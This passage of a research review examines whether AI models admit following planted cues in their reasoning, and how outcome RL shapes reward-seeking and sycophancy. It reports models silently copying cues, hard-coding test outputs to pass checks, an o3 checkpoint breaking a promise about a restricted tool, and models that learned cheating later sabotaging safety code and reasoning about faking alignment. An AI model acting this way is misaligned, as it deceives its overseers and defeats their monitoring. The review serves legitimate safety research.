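The cues differed just as widely. In the table, the influence rate is the number of switches divided by 5,976, the number of questions that carried each cue. The "pipeline" is Young's other classifier. It first searches for key phrases, then passes only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

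| Cue | Switched answers | Influence rate | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 2,829 | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
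| Claim that the model chose this answer before | 650 | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Cued answer moved to position (A) | 186 | 3% | not judged | not judged |

Models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than they acknowledged deferring to a professor or to their own supposed earlier choice. Young suggests that safety training may teach models to flag rule-breaking, which would lead them to mention the cue, but the experiment didn't test this.

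Young does not describe a control for accidental changes, such as rerunning the questions with a neutral phrase added. The 3% for the reordered options is within the 1% to 4% that Chua and Evans measured with such a phrase, so that cue may have had no effect. The rates for the stolen-answer and grader cues are far too high to be plausibly accidental.

The size of an effect also depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the cue. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), which tested three smaller models, cues about an earlier answer had the largest effect and metadata cues the smallest. That study wrote the supposed earlier answer into the model's side of the conversation, whereas Young only told the model about it.

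### How much of the number belongs to the judge

The two classifiers disagree most in the professor row of Young's data, where Sonnet's figure is 53.9% and the pipeline's is 97.3% on identical responses. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young traced the gap to what each classifier counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model switches to B, writes that the professor suggested B, and adds that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Sonnet, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the cue, does not count it because the model presents its argument for B as independent. There were 883 professor cases that only the pipeline accepted and 2 that only Sonnet accepted.

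The phrase search alone gave 96.8% for the professor cue, which left very few cases for the pipeline's panel of language models to decide. The gap arises mainly because the rule accepts any mention of the cue, while the judge requires the answer to depend on it.

Neither answer is fully right. The model in the example switched to B, so its suggestion that it reached B independently is probably false, and the strict judge has good reason to withhold credit. But someone monitoring the model would still learn from the text that it had seen a professor's opinion. A single yes-or-no rate groups such a response with either open admissions or complete silence.

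Other studies have drawn the line in other places. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) looks for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford. The one in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) requires the model to name the cue and state that it will adapt its answer, and doubtful cases count as failures. R1's published rates reflect this variety: 39% in the Anthropic study, 74.8% with Young's Sonnet judge and 94.8% with the pipeline. (The wording of the cues differed between the two studies as well.)

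If every judge were stricter or laxer by a constant amount, comparisons between models would still hold. Chua and Evans found a roughly constant shift when they reworded their judge's instructions, but the shifts in Young's data are larger. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, but its companion paper contradicts this. Young had no human labels to check either classifier against.

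Results also depend on whether a judge reads the chain of thought or the reply, which reasoning models write separately. Young used a keyword search and found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models mentioned the cue only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in the reply in 0.5%.

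This complicates the comparison with prompted models, because when a chat model thinks step by step, its chain of thought is usually part of the reply. Some of the gap Chua and Evans measured could therefore reflect a difference between working notes and text addressed to a user, regardless of the training signal. One could check this by having judges read only the reasoning models' replies.

### Does the training method predict acknowledgement?

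Young concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgement better than size does. The evidence against size is reasonable, because the number of parameters active for each token explained about 7% of the variation across the twelve models. But the study gives little support to the claim about method.

Young labels all twelve models as trained with some form of RL, and none as trained only by distillation. Eight are labelled with RL alone and four with both RL and SFT. The models with the highest and lowest acknowledgement rates, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Seed-1.6-Flash, are both labelled "RL", so the entire 50-point range occurs under one label. The eight RL models average 70.3% and the four mixed ones 65.4%, a difference of 5 points that is small compared with the spread within each group. The groups also differ in model size, since the mixed models have 7 to 32 billion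 parameters and several of the RL models are far larger.

The labels are also coarse, since R1 is labeled an RL model despite its extensive SFT. Most families contribute only one model, so a difference between labels could equally come from differences in the companies' data. Young's within-family comparisons do little to resolve this. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is newer than R1 and differs from it in more than one respect. Both OLMo models combine SFT and RL, but the 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged cues 81.0% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 56.9%, which looks more like an effect of size than of method.

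Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, came closer to the right comparison by sorting models that handle both images and text into ordinary instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained by SFT and reasoning models trained by RL. The main test used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Cues included a written hint, an asterisk beside an option, the order of the options and a thicker box around one object. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each chain of thought as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or not mentioning it.

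The RL-trained models acknowledged cues much more often than the others. The SFT-trained reasoning models, like the non-reasoning models, almost never did. This is tentative evidence that learning to reason by imitation doesn't transfer the habit, because the SFT class contained only two models and the RL class included Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training is largely undisclosed. The result also conflicts with the 48% for DeepSeek's Llama student. Both results could hold if a student acknowledges cues when its teacher's traces contain that kind of open deliberation, as DeepSeek's did. Neither study varied the traces to test this.

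Even the RL-trained models' habit of mentioning cues was limited to fairly obvious ones. They mentioned image cues less often than text cues. In a follow-up with text-only models, reasoning models acknowledged explicit cues slightly more often than other models, but they rarely acknowledged the order of the options, one of the features from the 2023 study.

### Cues that nobody states in the question

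A professor's opinion in the prompt is easy to notice and mention, but an AI agent more often finds such information in an email or file it opens while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, built a test called FACE-Eval around this difference. Each question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, has no single right answer and comes with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material such as Slack messages. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which an agent uses to fetch outside information.

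Across 15 open-weight models, 43% to 58% of answers sided with the user, depending on the condition. All 15 models recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came in a tool result than when it came in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A second judge model gave every model a higher rate, but both patterns held.

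An answer to a two-sided question can match the user's view by chance, so 43% to 58% is not an influence rate like the one Chua and Evans measured. Some of the answers that don't acknowledge the cue may be ones it didn't change. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

FACE-Eval also asked the models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models, but in four of those the main reason was that unrecorded tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message. FACE-Eval does not compare training methods, but it shows that moving the same sentence from one part of the input to another can change a single model's acknowledgement rate by more than the difference between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the professor cue.

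Models can also be influenced by ordinary details, without a planted hint. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) altered single details in 1,336 job applications and looked for those that changed a model's decisions but that it cited in no more than 30% of the decisions that flipped. QwQ-32B, the finished version of the reasoning model that Chua and Evans tested, had several such biases. It gave an advantage of 3.5 to 5.1 percentage points to applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black, 3.1 to 3.7 to women and 4.0 to applicants with better Spanish. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had unmentioned biases of similar size on gender and race. The advantage of reasoning models on planted cues may not carry over to these biases.

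### Being swayed

The higher acknowledgement rates of reasoning models say nothing about how often a cue changes their answers. Chua and Evans report the influence rates in an appendix and see no consistent difference between the two kinds of model. In percent, for the three pairs:

| Cue | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Thinking | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
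| Professor | 15.3 | 18.7 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Black square | 20.4 | 12.9 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| White square | 14.6 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Argument | 15.1 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Inserted answer | 21.7 | 9.2 | 30.1 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Wrong label | 15.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| "Are you sure?" | 22.4 | 4.5 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 14.2 | 7.2 |
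| Average | 17.8 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

(The paper gives a conflicting figure of 0.0% for Gemini Thinking on "Are you sure?". With that figure, its average would be 11.7%.)

R1 switched its answer less often than DeepSeek-V3 on six of the seven cues. The exception was the professor cue, where R1 switched slightly more often than V3 and was also most likely to acknowledge the cue. A small part of the overall difference may arise because R1 changes its answers less in general, since a neutral phrase changed 1.3% of its answers and 4.2% of V3's. The Gemini reasoning model's lower average switch rate comes mostly from the inserted-answer cue, and QwQ switched slightly more often than the larger model related to it.

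Multiplying the influence rate by the share of switches that went unacknowledged gives the rate of silent switching. On the professor cue, this rate was lower for the reasoning model in each pair, at about 8% for R1 against 14% for V3, 3% against 8% for the Gemini models, and 8% against 12% for the Qwen models. With the black squares, the DeepSeek gap was wider, at about 10% against 20%, but the other two pairs differed by only about a point. The reasoning models' openness about the cues therefore reduced hidden influence, by amounts ranging from large to almost nothing.

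Balasubramanian and colleagues measured susceptibility by comparing a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer with its accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. Their RL-trained models had smaller gaps than the others. This agrees with the result from the DeepSeek pair, but the classes of model again differed in much more than training method. Young found influence rates of 20% to 45% but tested no non-reasoning models, so the results show only that RL-trained models can still be swayed by a cue. Skill doesn't reliably protect a model either. MiniMax-M2.5 and R1 answered almost the same share of Young's questions correctly without a cue (86.8% and 86.9%), yet R1 was swayed twice as often.

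There is therefore much stronger evidence that prompted and RL-trained models differ in how often they admit using obvious cues than in how often they follow them. The only pair known to share a base model suggests that RL-trained reasoning is harder to sway, but R1's training also included SFT and preference rewards. None of these studies trained one base model with and without outcome RL and then measured how often a cue changed its answers.

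## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to follow cues or please its grader?

Outcome RL strengthens whatever makes a correct answer more likely. If following a cue does that, the reward should teach a model to follow it. Nothing scores the chain of thought, so training does not specifically reward mentioning the cue. Several research groups have built such situations and measured how a model's behavior changed during training. This design holds the starting weights fixed, unlike the comparisons between finished models.

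### A professor who is right three times out of four

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Gemma3-1B-it, a small Google model, on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt also gave a Stanford professor's guess at the answer, which was correct 75% of the time. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. A model that always copied the guess would score about 75% without doing any arithmetic.

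Whether the reward favours copying depends on how well the model calculates. If its own working gives the right answer on 40% of the problems, the same arithmetic as for the checking habit shows that one round of filtering multiplies the odds of copying by 1.875. The multiplier falls to 1 when the model can solve 75% of the problems by itself, and above that the reward favours calculation.

Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy levelled off near 75%. As training continued, the model copied wrong guesses more and more often, yet its chain of thought seldom contained the guessed number. This is a lenient test, because a chain of thought passes if the number appears for any reason.

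To find out where the answers came from, Jia and colleagues altered the guess by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. They made the change either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and used KL divergence to measure how far each change shifted the model's probabilities for the answer. They combined the two results into one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}$$

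If a change in the reasoning gives a divergence of 0.2 and the same change in the prompt gives 0.6, the score is −0.5. Ordinary RL kept pushing the score further below zero, which means the model increasingly took its answer directly from the prompt rather than from its reasoning.

Jia and colleagues then tried four changes to the training. All four kept the same rollouts and rewards and altered only the way GRPO updates the weights:

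- The *update mask* prevents the answer tokens from drawing directly on the prompt during the update, so they have to rely on the reasoning.
- The *gradient mask* lets the answer draw on the prompt but stops the update from strengthening that connection.
- *CoT gradient* lets only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights.
- *FACT* distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, in a direction chosen to make the task harder, and trains the model to cope.

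Each change made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT gradient also made it much more accurate on problems with a wrong guess, so it reduced the copying as well as exposing it. Every run used the same base model, problems and reward, so the label "outcome RL" is too coarse to predict this disposition, at least in a one-billion-parameter model on a narrow task.

### Exploits that go unmentioned

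Jia and colleagues ran a similar experiment in programming. They gave Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters a faulty program and some tests, and rewarded any repair that passed those tests. The models could earn the reward by writing a lookup table that listed the expected output for each test input. In the main results, the pass rate on the visible tests approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests stalled at around 32%. The chain of thought almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary RL or with the gradient mask. It revealed the table much more often with the other three changes, but the models kept using it.

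Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had reported the same failure to mention cues a year earlier, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They built six training environments that rewarded a wrong answer and included a cue pointing to it. The model learned to exploit the cue on more than 99% of prompts in every environment, but in five of the six it mentioned the cue in less than 2% of its responses. It had no need to write the cue down, because the cue gave the answer away and left nothing to work out. Training did not penalise mentions, so the model did not learn to hide the cue to avoid punishment.

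These environments are deliberately extreme. They always rewarded following the cue, whereas a cue in ordinary training data would be rarer and less reliable. The results show that outcome RL can produce a strong habit that leaves no sign in the model's reasoning, but not how often this happens when nobody plants the cue.

### Does RL make reasoning more open when the cue is absent from training?

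The same Anthropic study tested models on cues that were not a deliberate part of their training. Averaged over the six types of cue that Young later adapted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the answers that the cue changed, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Yanda Chen and colleagues then tested whether more outcome RL on hard mathematics and coding problems would raise such rates. The rates first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU questions and 41% on GPQA questions, then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

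Jia and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on mathematics problems without cues and added wrong hints only during testing. As ordinary RL continued, the model wrote less and less often that it was following a hint. With CoT gradient, it followed the hints about as often, but the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases.

Such conflicts likely arise because the effect depends on the training data, as Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They started from Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, which had both already learned long reasoning from written traces. They trained copies of each with GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture, rewarding only correct answers and proper format.

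Their main measure uses a separate model, the *monitor*, which reads each chain of thought and judges whether a cue or other intervention affected the answer. The score is the share of affected responses that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected responses that it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% gives a score of 0.60. Unlike the acknowledgement rate, this measure penalises false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gives a score of 0.

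The table shows the average change for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain and plateau resemble the Anthropic result. However, Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain to the highest score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain from that peak. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate real progress, so this method exaggerates the contrast between the two phases. The differences between kinds of data are harder to explain this way, because the method was the same for every run. Training on science made Qwen3-4B's reasoning slightly less informative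 even on science questions, and much less informative on code and on a test of whether a model hides its abilities.

Instruction-following data also helped when it came later. Copies that trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 on instruction following reached the highest peaks, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the DeepSeek student. Without the instruction data, the peaks were 0.542 and 0.420. Some of the gain could come from extra training, because the two-stage copies trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800. Instruction-following tasks require a model to keep track of details in the prompt, which may make it more likely to write a cue down.

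Higher scores on this measure do not mean that the reasoning determines the answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, where attention is how strongly the network draws on earlier tokens. More informative reasoning often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. This seems to conflict with Jia and colleagues' account, in which the problem is a direct route from prompt to answer. Both could be true if attention to the prompt brings the cue into the written reasoning even when the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning. A monitor would benefit from the cue appearing there whether or not the answer depends on it.

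A model's skill poorly predicted how informative its reasoning was, just as it poorly predicted susceptibility in Young's data. The correlation between task scores and informativeness changed sign from one domain to another. Training on very hard problems barely made reasoning more informative, and allowing longer responses during training sometimes made it less informative while improving performance.

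### What the model believes its grader wants

All these experiments use cues that point to an answer, so they can't isolate a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. When Young told models which answer the automatic grader expected, they switched answers on 47% of questions, but a model that aims only to answer correctly might also switch, because a grader's answer key is good evidence of the correct answer.

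Researchers call the strategy *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each occurring without the other. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A coding model might notice that it could cheat on the tests but solve the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. This is reward-seeking without hacking, though from outside it looks like good behaviour.

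In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, devised a way to detect reward-seeking. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed. To change the belief, they fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treated a false claim about the grader's wishes as fact. They did not state the claim in the prompt, because capable models may disbelieve such statements or recognise a test and act accordingly.

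One such belief would not settle the matter. If documents say that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, the model may use more of them because it has just read about them or because it infers that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies on opposite claims. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and the user prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

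$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{user opposes it})-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{user prefers it})$$

where $f$ is the feature in question. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the user would have a negative gap. The user's place in the formula can also go to OpenAI's leadership or to a fictional EU regulation.

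Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three stylistic features, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat. If later checkpoints were only better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

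In the higher-stakes honesty test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. According to one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
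|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents did not create that dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. RL seems to have made the model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader wants. In a second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, the gap between the two sets of documents was also small early in training and large late in training.

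The motive was sometimes visible in the reasoning. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about what the grader would reward and answered 4. On evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at one in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed some cases.

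Højmark and colleagues also checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it was trained to please. A version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in Redwood's weaker reward hacker, which was built from Kimi K2.5.

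The trend in o3 may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and a single null result could reflect a smaller amount of RL, different tasks or a weaker model. Still, it is evidence that outcome RL does not automatically produce reward-seeking. The o3 trend also comes from a single run whose data and rewards are not public, so we can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

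### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, is the most direct attempt at a theory of when such a trait should spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common, which van der Weij and colleagues verified in experiments across RL pipelines. *Physics of RL*, a separate forum post built around a toy model, hypothesises that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

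A simplified example shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model receives 100 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy multiplies that strategy's frequency, relative to unrewarded behaviour, by 1.1. The model sometimes uses a trick that works in only one environment. It also has a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, which it initially uses 1,000 times less often than the trick.

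If all 100 updates come from the trick's environment, both strategies grow equally and the trick remains 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, only 10 of them reward the trick, while all 100 reward the general strategy. The general strategy then grows $1.1^{90}$, or about 5,300, times as much as the trick and ends up roughly five times as common. This assumes that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also become dominant with enough variety, even when it starts out very rare.

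However, solving each task as intended also works on every task. Variety puts narrow tricks at a disadvantage, but it favors reward-seeking over honest work only if the graders sometimes reward the wrong thing, because a reward-seeking model then scores higher. When graders reward only the intended behavior, both strategies produce the same behavior and earn the same reward, so which one training favors may depend on which was more common to begin with.

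A related line of work borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which in its general form splits the change in a trait's average score into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar{s}=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Here $s$ is the trait's score in a given response, $w$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability (averaging 1), and $\Delta s$ is any change in the score of the same response. For a trait visible in the text, such as checking a result by a second method, the same response always has the same score, so the transmission term is zero. In the earlier example, 10% of rollouts included such a check, and one round of filtering gave those rollouts an average $w$ of 0.75/0.435, or about 1.72. The selection term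 is then 0.1 × 1.72 − 0.1, or about 0.07, so the share of rollouts with a check rises from 10% to about 17%.

The equation is true by definition for any training method. It becomes a prediction only with an assumption about $w$, for instance that higher-reward responses gain probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a test of this that tracked features inside a model during 20 steps of GRPO on school mathematics, with a reward that depended only on correct answers. The training froze the first 12 layers, so a given response always produced the same feature scores and the transmission term was again zero. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size and path of the change varied. A trait can therefore spread because it accompanies correct answers, even if it does not help produce them.

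### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Learning to exploit one kind of reward can also change what a model does elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in real coding environments where cheating was possible. Since RL can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, they first taught the models about the cheats through synthetic documents or a prompt. One cheat was to make the program exit before any test could fail, with a code that signals success.

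Around the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When a model worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. Further training on human preferences in ordinary chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

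MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, as did making the later safety training more varied. In a third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, they told the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

That last result suggests that the reward alone did not create the disposition. The cheating and its reward were the same with and without the inoculating prompt, yet the effects on the model's other behaviour were very different. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining had linked cheating with other bad conduct, and that a prompt permitting the cheating breaks the link. On this account, the reward taught the model to cheat, but much of the other bad conduct came from what the base model had already learned. Inoculation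 is only a partial remedy, though. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data that rewarded beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a broader RL run. The model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, even when the added data came from a single domain. This training went beyond outcome RL because it rewarded the traits themselves, but it suggests that RL on any behaviour with broad associations, not only cheating, generalises widely.

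In most of these experiments, a fixed rule could decide whether an answer earned its reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a language model as the grader, and reports that the grader's traits can pass to another model through its scores, even when the scored responses consist only of numbers or syllables. The signal was small, but the transfer built up over training and persisted after the scores had stopped distinguishing between responses. A language model that grades answers in outcome RL may therefore act as a teacher.

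## Which method makes a model more sycophantic?

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's or an authority's stated view at the expense of accuracy. The professor cue and "Are you sure?" are mild tests of it, and their results for reasoning models were inconclusive. Researchers had already studied sycophancy in ordinary chat models and usually attributed it to training on human preferences.

### Rewards for agreement

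In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chat assistants across four kinds of free-form task. They also examined a large set of human judgements comparing pairs of responses. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic response above a correct one.

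Newer reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On school mathematics, reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to the user's answer in 25% to 87% of cases, depending on the model.

Suppose a user writes that 7 × 8 is 54. A reward model that favors agreement scores 54 above 56, and RL then makes agreement more likely. Outcome RL removes that incentive because a rule-based check gives 56 a reward of 1 and 54 a reward of 0, whatever the user believes. But it does little to remove a habit of deferring that the model already has, because ordinary training problems in math and code rarely include a user's opinion. Without an opinion to defer to, the model can't be penalized for deferring. The expected change in the habit is therefore zero, apart from side effects, as with the neutral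 habit in the earlier arithmetic.

The result is different when the training problems include a mistaken user. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on three 7-billion-parameter models, using prompts in which a user disputes a right answer or asserts a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.8% of questions truthfully without pressure but only 13.2% after a challenge. GRPO raised its truthfulness after a challenge to 45.2%. The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of pressure. A Llama 2 model that learned to withstand challenges scored 14.2% on questions with a false assertion, compared with 6.8% before training and 28.0% in the main GRPO run.

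Beigi and colleagues also compared SFT and RL on the same reasoning text, which a search procedure had drawn from each model. Qwen2.5 reached 39.4% under challenge after SFT and 59.6% after RL. Their RL also rewarded each step that made the right answer more certain, so this large gap doesn't show the effect of outcome rewards alone. GRPO, which used outcome rewards, scored only 3 to 6 points higher than SFT in five of six comparisons and about 7 points lower in the other.

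### Does preference training add sycophancy to a reasoning model?

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests models on synthetic mathematics problems that contradict themselves. A model fails if it goes along with the contradiction and offers a solution. GPT 5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed on 36.03% of the problems at its high reasoning setting. Excluding problems that were beyond its ability raised the rate to 70.24%. An increase that large requires excluding nearly half the problems or more, so the result depends heavily on how one judges ability.

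The study then applied SimPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and sycophantic failures became more common. The study concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) amplifies the problem. But SimPO uses neither rollouts nor a separate reward model, so the experiment is better evidence about preference data than about RL. A model may also solve a contradictory problem because it missed the contradiction rather than because it deferred to the user.

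If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, the habit should jump at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage. They used three tests:

- *Caving* is the share of initially correct answers to mathematical and medical questions that a model abandons when the user objects. The objections escalate from simple disagreement to citing sources.
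- *Opinion agreement* is how often the model sides with a user who has described their own beliefs, where 50% would be neutral.
- *Social sycophancy* covers responses that validate the user, avoid direct advice or accept a doubtful premise.

Two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, went through SFT, then a preference method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RL with checkable rewards. Their scores, in percent, were:

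| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Caving | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion agreement | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion agreement | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

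Across all three models and tests, the sycophancy score after SFT was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Human preferences may still contribute to the SFT scores. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. Some of the apparent effect of SFT could be sycophancy learned from those models' text.

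The last column suggests that outcome RL can change such habits. In OLMo 3, the RL stage raised opinion agreement by 11.7 points, more than SFT and DPO combined. The same stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3, and its effects on the other tests were small. Yang and colleagues scored each stage's training text to find the sources of sycophancy, but they had no RL responses to score because the developers released only prompts and rewards for that stage. The cause of OLMo 3's increase is therefore unknown, and the result comes from a single training run.

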